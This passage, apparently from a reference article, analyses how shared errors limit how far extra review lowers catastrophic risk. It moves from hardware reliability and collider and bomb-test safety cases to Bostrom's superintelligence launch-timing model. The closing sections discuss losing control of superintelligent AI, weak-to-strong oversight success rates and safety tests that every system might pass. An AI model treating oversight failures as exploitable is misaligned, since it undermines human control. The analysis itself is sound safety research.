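Other critics object to how researchers produce and use such figures. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed published estimates of the chance of human extinction and similar disasters. They found that each method of estimating these risks had its uses, but complained that researchers kept citing figures from poor applications of the methods when better ones were available. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the same field, warns that researchers may build their own values into a risk analysis that affects people who don't share them,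 and that others may use the feared catastrophe to justify dangerous actions.

Readers can also give a published number more authority than its author intended. Ord warned readers not to treat his estimates of existential risk as precise, since he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people may anchor on them anyway. People similarly gave Compton's figure of three in a million more weight than he intended.

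The critics are right to reject any single figure for the floor. Two defensible priors give answers that differ by a factor of 100 million, so we can't determine even the order of magnitude. A report that gave a floor of one in a million would be presenting a guess about the prior as a result, and it would help readers more to state the guess itself.

But officials who weigh expected deaths and then approve a test are assuming that the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong is below some limit, even if they refuse to put a number on that chance. Ord and colleagues worked out a limit of 0.15% for the LHC. Officials may have good reasons for their assumption, but nobody will think to ask for those reasons unless somebody works out the limit.

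## Can more time, review and independent arguments lower the floor?

More time, review and independent arguments can lower the floor, but usually by much less than multiplying the odds of error would suggest. If a test has two safety arguments, a second argument lowers the floor because both must be unsound before the case for safety fails. But if the two share even a small fraction of their errors, those shared errors soon make up nearly all of the remaining risk, and further arguments add almost nothing.

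Ord and colleagues discuss this in reply to a pessimistic objection. Any argument might contain a flaw, including any new one that somebody offers in support of the old, so the situation looks hopeless. They agree that the chance of error never reaches zero, but reply that it can shrink. If A₁ and A₂ stand for "the first argument is sound" and "the second argument is sound", then

P(¬A₁ and ¬A₂) < P(¬A₁)

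They state this for independent arguments, but it holds for almost any pair. It needs only some chance that the second argument is sound when the first is not. Independence matters for the size of the improvement:

P(¬A₁ and ¬A₂) = P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂|¬A₁)

The last factor is the chance that the second argument fails when the first has failed. For independent arguments, this is the second one's ordinary chance of failing. If the second argument always repeats the first one's mistakes, the factor is one and the second adds no assurance.

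### Errors that two arguments share

Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error. If the arguments are independent, both fail once in a million cases. But suppose a tenth of each argument's errors are *common-cause errors*, single mistakes that defeat both arguments at once. Such a mistake occurs once in 10,000 cases, so the arguments fail together about a hundred times as often as independent arguments would.

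Engineers know this problem from machines with backup parts. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines within minutes. The ash caused all four failures, which would have been almost impossible on one flight if they had been unrelated.

The usual way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides, calls the most common model of such failures. Let q be the chance that one argument is unsound, and β the fraction of its errors that also defeat the other argument. A shared error then has probability βq, and each argument has a separate error with probability (1 − β)q. Both arguments fail if a shared error occurs or if two separate errors coincide:

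joint failure ≈ βq + (1 − β)²q²

With n arguments, the second term becomes (1 − β)ⁿqⁿ, which quickly shrinks to nothing, while βq stays the same. If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance that all the arguments fail is as follows:

| Number of arguments | No shared errors | 1% of errors shared | 10% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
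| 3 | 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 10 | practically zero | 10 in a million | 100 in a million |

Ord and colleagues suggest that replication, independent arguments and mutual criticism could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. In this model, a thousandfold reduction would require three arguments that share no more than about one error in 1,000.

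Engineers rarely assume a shared fraction that low. The NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) puts it at about a tenth of all failures, and finds that adding more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. Rausand describes a checklist of about 40 questions in an international safety standard, which gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment and on precautions such as keeping units apart. Even a small shared fraction can dominate the result. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes with the same title as Rausand's slides, considers ten components that each fail once in 100 times. All ten would fail together once in 10²⁰ times if they were independent, but once in 10,000 if 1% of the failures were shared.

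These values may sometimes be too high. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns that uncertainties in such models can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for shared failures.

The values also come from hardware, and nobody seems to have measured β for safety arguments. The closest precedent is software, because its faults, like an argument's, are mistakes in design. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the model to software in digital control systems.

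A tenth is probably optimistic for arguments about unprecedented tests. The RHIC reviews based their two main limits on different evidence, the Moon and supernovae, and their authors worked on different continents. Yet neither limit covered a strangelet that was both slow and short-lived.

Separate teams can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task, so that one program could compensate for another's faults. The combination was more reliable than a single program, but much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Programmers tend to make similar errors, and some inputs are hard for everybody. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so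 the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Two physicists who check an argument separately may likewise both make a mistake at its hardest step.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that an error defeats either one argument or all of them. In practice, an error may defeat several but not all. A large mistake about how many high-energy cosmic rays exist would weaken two of the three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless, but would not affect the third, which is that the black holes would evaporate.

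### When the shared errors are the most dangerous ones

The floor also depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument contains an error. In the running example, the chance of an error and the chance of catastrophe given an error are both 1 in 1,000, so the floor is 1 in a million. A second argument that shares a tenth of its errors with the first lowers the floor to about 1 in 10 million, if shared errors are no more dangerous than others.

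They may well be more dangerous. Two teams seldom make the same slip in arithmetic, so the errors they share are more often mistakes in the background science, which could make several unlikely dangers real at once. Suppose a shared error leads to catastrophe five times as often as the average error does, or once in 200 cases. The floor with two arguments is then

10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁷

which is only half the original. If a shared error is ten times as dangerous as the average one, shared errors account for the whole of the original floor, and no number of extra arguments of this kind will lower it.

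This is the only situation in which the floor stays the same no matter how long people prepare. It is extreme, since it requires every unshared error to be harmless. But the calculation shows that a second argument can make the case for safety look ten times stronger while reducing the risk by much less.

### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers have combined arguments in this way for decades. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a "two-legged" argument for the software in its reactor protection system. In such an argument, one leg might concern the quality of the design process, and the other the results of examining and testing the finished system.

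Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to work out how much a second leg adds. In their analysis, each leg combines some evidence with some assumptions. Suppose engineers want to show that a protection system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If they run 4,603 trials without a failure, they can be 99% confident of this, as long as the trials resemble real emergencies. If α is the doubt that the evidence leaves and p is the chance that the assumptions are false, then

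total doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

To be cautious, the formula counts the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false. It is the formula for total risk with the chance of failure after an error set at its maximum. If the engineers are 99% sure that the trials are realistic, their total doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt from the trials alone. More trials would reduce α, but p would still be 1%.

A second leg can reduce the part of the doubt that comes from p. Bloomfield and Littlewood work through cases in which α and p are both 10% for a leg based on testing:

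| Legs | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One testing leg | – | 81% |
| Two testing legs that always fail together | 10% | 81% |
| Two testing legs that partly overlap | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two testing legs, no more overlap than chance | 1% | 89.1% |
| One testing leg and one proof, independent | 1% | 98.1% |

Combining a test with a proof works best here, partly because the calculation treats a proof with true assumptions as certain. The proof alone would give 90%. The other figures are lower limits because they include no extra confidence for having two good testing legs instead of one.

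Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the legs of real safety arguments are independent. Engineers who discover that their trials were unrealistic have learned that they do not understand the system very well, so they should also trust their other assumptions less. Dependence can also help, because somebody who knows an argument's weak points can design a second argument to cover them. In the LHC's safety review, for example, an error that undermines the argument from evaporation tends to strengthen the one from electric charge. A second argument designed this way must rely on weaker assumptions, so it usually needs more evidence.

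### Why more testing cannot give very high assurance

With ordinary machines, engineers can check an argument by running the machine for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini showed that even this cannot establish very high reliability. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

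t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Civil aircraft rules require some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system has an even chance of running that long without failure would take a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Such a strict limit makes sense because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

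An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but most of their final confidence then comes from the starting belief rather than the tests.

Removing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, but total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early and are left with those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

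Reviewing an argument probably follows the same pattern. Readers soon find the obvious mistakes, then find fewer with each further month of the same kind of reading. The remaining mistakes could still be serious, because how hard an error is to notice has little to do with how much damage it could do.

A record of past success lowers the estimated chance of failure only slowly. Under another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, an observer who began with no opinion should put a method's chance of failing next time at 1 in n + 2 if it has succeeded in all n previous attempts. After ten sound safety arguments in a row, the chance that the next one is unsound would still be 1 in 12.

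### When agreement is a warning

Agreement among witnesses normally makes a claim more believable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated when it makes the claim less believable. Their main example is a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But suppose 1 line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else. In a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

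If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, one identification raises the probability of guilt to about 79%, and three raise it to 94%. Further identifications lower it, to about 59% when ten witnesses agree, because ten honest witnesses would hardly ever all recognise even a guilty person, so a biased line-up becomes a likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to condemn.

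Confidence falls in this way only when honest checks would often disagree. Nearly all competent physicists who examine a sound argument should approve it, so unanimous approval is not in itself a reason to suspect a fault. But John Ellis said that the result of the reviews at CERN was a foregone conclusion. Unanimous approval from such a review can lower confidence, as it does when every witness at a line-up picks the suspect.

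Another example from Gunn and colleagues fits safety arguments better. Encryption software often has to check that a large number is prime, which it does by repeating a test. Each repetition lets a number that is not prime slip through at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 repetitions the chance of a mistake should be about 3 in 10³⁹. But a stray error in the computer's memory can change the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ in a month. If f is that chance and k is the number of repetitions, then

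chance of a wrong acceptance = 4⁻ᵏ(1 − f) + f

The result can never be lower than f, so running the test again is almost pointless after about 21 repetitions. Error-correcting memory removes most of the problem because it deals with the fault that all the repetitions share.

### Which errors does each remedy catch?

The value of extra preparation depends on what people do with it. The following ratings are rough judgements, based on how each remedy works and on the cases of Kelvin, the bomb tests and the colliders:

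| Remedy | Calculation errors | Modelling errors | Theory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation | Most | Few | None |
| Machine-checked proof | Nearly all | None | None |
| Outside critics and red teams | Some | Many | Few |
| Direct measurement | Few | Wrong values, but not missing processes | Some |
| Smaller trial runs | Some | Many, if the danger grows gradually | Some, if the danger grows gradually |

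Ord and colleagues think replication is the most effective way to remove many errors. It works well against slips. Someone who had recalculated the collision rates in the first RHIC report would soon have noticed the one that was 300 times too high. But repeating a calculation with the same model also repeats the model's faults, so anyone who had carefully repeated Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age would have got the same wrong answer. Replication also requires people to act when results differ. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators lost the spacecraft even though their methods had given different results for months.

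A machine-checked proof is a more thorough form of replication. A computer checks that every step follows from the ones before, so it can catch nearly all mistakes in the reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that better techniques would greatly reduce errors in proofs, and proof-checking software can now handle research-level mathematics. Their other reservation still applies, which is that a proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the real system may differ from that description.

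A formal check of the Mars Climate Orbiter's software against its written specification could have exposed the wrong units. Formal checking would have helped less with the 1946 ignition report. A computer could have confirmed that, under the report's assumptions about energy gain and loss, a flat wave of fusion would die out, but it could not have ruled out the other modes of burning that the report left open.

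Work on assurance cases reflects this limit. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats logical soundness as one of four ways to judge a safety case, along with probability, a search for objections, and the risks that remain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a method for expressing confidence in an argument as a probability, based on how the argument divides its claims into smaller ones. Software can check whether the smaller claims together imply the main one, but somebody still has to judge how far the evidence supports each of them.

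Outside critics are more useful against modelling errors, because they can ask what a calculation leaves out. Ord and colleagues recommend splitting experts into a blue team, which tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then repeatedly criticise each other's work and revise their models. RHIC had no official red team, and outsiders found the main flaws after the reviews had been published. A red team with the same scientific training as the blue team will still miss errors shared by their whole field.

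Measurement replaces an assumption with an observation, as the Oak Ridge experiments did for the nitrogen reaction. It can also uncover a gap in theory. Wartime physicists, for example, found that deuterium reacts with tritium a hundred times more readily than they had expected. But people can measure only what they think to measure. The physicists who worked out the correct figure for lithium-7 in 1954 had probably still not found the main reason for Castle Bravo's yield.

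Smaller trial runs avoid some of this difficulty, because they can reveal a problem that nobody has thought of. Engineers build prototypes and change a trusted design in small steps, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend both where possible. These methods work when a system's behaviour changes smoothly enough for a small trial to give warning of what a large one would do, but less well when a danger appears suddenly at some threshold. If CERN raised a collider's energy in steps, each step would test its models of ordinary collisions but might not reveal a dangerous particle that appears only at the next step. A new design can also differ too much from the trusted one. The Mike test went almost exactly as Los Alamos had predicted, but that was limited evidence about Bravo, which used a different fuel.

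Ord and colleagues suggest another check for dangers that come in many sizes. If an argument also implies how often smaller disasters should happen, people can compare that rate with the record. This works for asteroids, since small ones hit the Earth fairly often, but not for vacuum decay, which has no smaller version.

### Limiting the damage from an error

People can also lower the floor without finding errors, by making a catastrophe less likely if the argument is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Those who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safety mechanism. In the running example, a backup that works nine times out of ten would lower the floor tenfold, about as much as a second argument that shares a tenth of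 its errors with the first.

A backup precaution must not depend on the safety argument it backs up. Before Castle Bravo, the planners based their danger zone on the fallout forecast, so when the forecast was wrong, the zone was wrong too. Moving people off the nearest inhabited atolls would have protected them despite the bad forecast. William Ogle's extra distance for aircraft was a precaution of this kind, because it allowed for an error in the official limit on the yield.

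Being able to stop a test helps only if the disaster develops slowly and gives some warning. Plaga's plan to stop the LHC at the first sign of long-lived black holes could have limited how many the machine made, but it could not have removed one already inside the Earth. Nobody could put out a burning atmosphere or contain a bubble of new vacuum. Once people have decided to run a test with dangers like these, they can lower the floor only by reducing the chance of an error in the safety argument.

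### What the time has to buy

More time can lower the floor if people use it for checks that can succeed where the original argument fails, such as a new measurement or an argument from different physics. Once a group has corrected the slips in its calculation, spending another year repeating it will do little. A tenfold reduction seems realistic with good independent checks, but a thousandfold reduction would need evidence that the checks share almost no errors.

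Below that, the limit comes from assumptions that everyone involved shares, which a longer schedule does not reliably remove. Ten more years of review in the 1860s would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age, because physicists did not work out how fusion powers the Sun until the 1930s.

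## What does a floor imply for how long to prepare?

A floor usually matters more to whether people should run a dangerous test than to when they should run it. If preparation cannot lower the floor, people face that part of the risk however long they wait. A small floor therefore hardly changes the best date. A floor rules out the test on its own only if it is higher than the greatest risk people will accept.

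Good independent checks can lower a floor somewhat, but its effect on timing is easiest to see if it stays constant.

### The cost of waiting

The risk-reduction curve plots the probability of catastrophe against the time spent preparing. Waiting often prolongs other dangers, so it may be better to act before the curve stops falling. For example, a patient who needs a risky heart operation might benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but might also die of heart disease first.

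In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this comparison to superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than people. He assumes that a successful launch would lead to cures for disease and ageing, and that a failed one would kill everyone. About 170,000 people now die every day, so people would also die during a delay. He cites an earlier, simpler model by Binder (2021), which weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk humanity faces while it waits.

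Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that these people will live for another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would last on average if they always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are then m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

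1 − m₁/m₀ = 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

If people can choose the date, they can reduce the risk first. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk of launching after t years is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate of safety progress. If each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, r is about 0.105. The number of years a person can then expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

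The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

With an initial risk of 50%, life expectancy is highest if the launch is delayed by about 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Life expectancy is then about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

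The target of 19% is the same for any higher starting risk. People who repeat the calculation every year will therefore get a shorter delay each time as the actual risk falls towards 19%, and will eventually launch. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had worried that they would always get the same delay and never launch.

### Adding a floor

Bostrom's curve falls towards zero, so with enough time people could make the risk as small as they liked. The following extension, which is this reference's own and not Bostrom's, adds a constant floor f:

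P(t) = f + a·e^(−rt)

Here a is the part of the initial risk that preparation can remove. People should keep waiting as long as the extra safety is worth more than the extra deaths. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero shows that the two balance when

r·a·e^(−rt) + m₁ = m₀(1 − P(t))

The first term is the rate at which the risk is falling, and the small m₁ allows for the years people live while they wait. The right-hand side is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. Substituting the formula for P(t) and solving for t gives the best wait:

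t* = (1/r) ln[a(m₀ + r) / (m₀(1 − f) − m₁)]

When f = 0, this is Bostrom's own result. If the expression in square brackets is between 0 and 1, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The effect of the floor depends on whether it is already part of the initial 50% or comes on top of it. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best waits are as follows:

| Floor | Floor included in the 50% | Floor added to the 50% |
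|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 5 minutes shorter | 5 minutes longer |
| 1% | 9.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 6.7 years | 11.6 years |
| 40% | Launch at once | 14.4 years |

A floor makes success less likely, so people who die during the wait lose less by missing the launch. For this reason alone, a floor of 20% lengthens the best wait by about 2.2 years. If the floor comes on top of the 50% (a = 0.5), nothing else changes, and the best wait rises to 11.6 years.

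If the floor is part of the 50%, however, safety work can remove only 30 percentage points of risk (a = 0.3). Each year of work then removes less risk, which shortens the best wait by about 4.8 years. This outweighs the effect of the smaller loss from waiting, so the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

Which column applies depends on where the 50% came from. If it is an overall judgement of the danger, it should already include the chance that the safety argument is unsound, so the floor is part of it. If it is the risk calculated in a safety report, it is valid only if the argument is sound, so the floor must be added.

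Misjudging the floor when choosing a launch date reduces life expectancy far less than the floor itself does. Planners who overlooked a floor of 20% would launch after 9.4 years, whether the floor is part of the 50% or comes on top of it, and would lose only about 1% of life expectancy by choosing the wrong date. The floor itself reduces life expectancy at the best date from about 910 years to about 780 if it is part of the 50%, and to about 690 if it comes on top.

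Other assumptions change the best wait about as much as a floor of 20% does. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

For AI, a floor of several per cent is quite conceivable. If one AI safety argument in ten is unsound, and launching based on an unsound one leads to catastrophe half the time, the floor is 5%, and the best length of time to wait changes by about six months.

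Bostrom's more detailed model has no floor either, but its curve flattens in a similar way. He expects safety work to speed up once people have a system they could launch, because they can then study it directly. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, slower for several more years, and very slow after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause once such a system exists is therefore a few months or a few years. Once progress has nearly stopped, a true floor and a very slow decline in risk differ little over a human lifetime.

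### When even a small floor matters

In Bostrom's model, a floor rules out launching altogether only if it exceeds 97%. Below that, launching eventually gives people alive today a longer life expectancy than never launching.

Replying to a reader, Bostrom said it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis. The figure is only the risk at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy. It leaves out much that people care about, such as how they feel about risking the years they already expect to live.

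People who would accept only a tiny risk are in a very different position. Suppose they will launch only when the total risk has fallen to some limit c. They have to wait for

t = (1/r) ln[a / (c − f)]

years, which has an answer only if the limit is above the floor. With a = 0.5 and 10% progress a year, reaching a limit of one in a million takes about 125 years without a floor. A floor of half that size adds less than seven years. But if the floor is also one in a million, the risk never quite reaches the limit, however long they wait. They then have to give up the launch, accept a higher limit or find a way to lower the floor.

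Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a limit of this kind for AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed capping the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1% a month. Gan combines a similar cap with a deadline, because a country that delays too long may lose its lead to a rival. In his main scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without extra protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months, even if a company used all its computing power for safety research. The deadline allows 30 months for all development, which leaves little room if safety research is less productive than expected.

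Gan is uncertain how fast safety research works, but his model sets no limit on how far research can reduce the danger. If there were a floor equal to half of the permitted risk, researchers would have to halve the removable risk one more time, and the minimum preparation time would rise to about 20 months. If the floor were above the permitted risk, no amount of research would be enough.

### Future generations

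Giving weight to people not yet born lowers the risk that seems worth taking. A reader of Bostrom's paper tested this with an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. The best wait for people alive today is 8 months. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

Bostrom's earlier work gave future generations far more weight than this. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A floor of one in a million is a hundred times larger than that reduction, so by the same reckoning it represents an expected loss of at least 10 billion lives. Haggstrom has long been uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally. He objects to the 2026 paper partly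 because it focuses on people alive today and does not discuss consent. He thinks a launch would need consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

But a large expected loss is not always a reason to wait, because future generations would also lose everything if some other disaster wiped out humanity in the meantime. Binder's model deals with this. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. For a curve without a floor, this means launching when the risk has fallen to

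λ / (λ + r)

where λ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, assuming that a successful launch would end those dangers. If λ is one in 1,000 and safety progress is again 10% a year, the target is just under 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, reaching it takes about 38 years. A floor of one in a million would still move that date by only a few minutes.

The target falls to one in a million only if the background risk is about one in ten million a year. Caring about future generations therefore makes such a small floor important only if people also believe that humanity would be very safe while it waited, or that some risks are wrong to take whatever the alternative. Otherwise, a long wait is itself a serious danger to those generations.

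### How far the bomb and collider cases carry over

A collider does not cure disease or prevent other disasters, so its success would not change the death rate. In Bostrom's go/no-go formula, m₁ then equals m₀, and the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to zero. That is too strict because it ignores the value of knowledge. Bostrom also gives a version that weights years of life by their quality. In that version, if a collider's discoveries made everyone's life one part in a million better, people alive today could tolerate a risk of about one in a million.

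This is why a floor far too small to affect Bostrom's dates can still determine whether a collider should run. Adrian Kent proposed limiting the risk of catastrophe to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is unsound, and the chance of catastrophe after an error is one in a billion, the floor is 10⁻¹³, a hundred times Kent's limit. If both Kent's limit and this floor are right, more study of the same kind will never justify running the machine for a year.

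The risk-reduction curve also means something different in the physics cases, where it tracks only what people know, because study could not change the physical facts. The curve can therefore go up as well as down. For RHIC, it went up when critics pointed out the short-lived strangelets, whereas Bostrom's smooth curve has no such setbacks.

Preparation for AI can change the system itself, because developers can retrain it if it behaves badly, limit what it can do or choose a different design. Bostrom distinguishes this work from safety work that only provides information about the system, although his basic model combines both in a single rate of progress.

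He also has a model that separates them. In it, the people in charge do not know at the outset how dangerous the system is, and they treat seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Their best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date.

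This is closer to the physicists' position, and it has a similar weakness. Bostrom assumes that the tests respond to the real danger. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system does not improve between tests. Ten passes would reduce the average estimated risk from 50% to about 4%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests are useless and every system passes, safe or not. After the same ten passes, the estimated risk is about 12%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the tests are useless, which further passes cannot rule out. A different kind of test would help more than repeating the same one, as it would when checking a number on a computer with faulty memory.

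We can therefore infer little from the floors in physics about how large a floor for AI might be. AI developers can reduce the danger in ways the physicists could not, but estimates of the risk from AI also start much higher. The reasoning about shared errors also applies to AI, because work on a system and tests of it may depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### The "Compton constant"

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes the name "Compton constant" for the chance that people will lose control of superintelligent AI. The name comes from a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, that Arthur Compton supported the Trinity test because the estimated chance of igniting the atmosphere was low enough. The paper gives that estimate as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article. The researchers hope to estimate the constant by measuring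 how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In their four test games, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time when the stronger system was ahead by 400 points on a chess-style rating scale. They stress that the games are much simpler than real supervision, so these results are not estimates of the constant. An estimate made this way would be a calculated risk that assumes the games and the model are adequate, so the floor would matter only if the estimate were very low.
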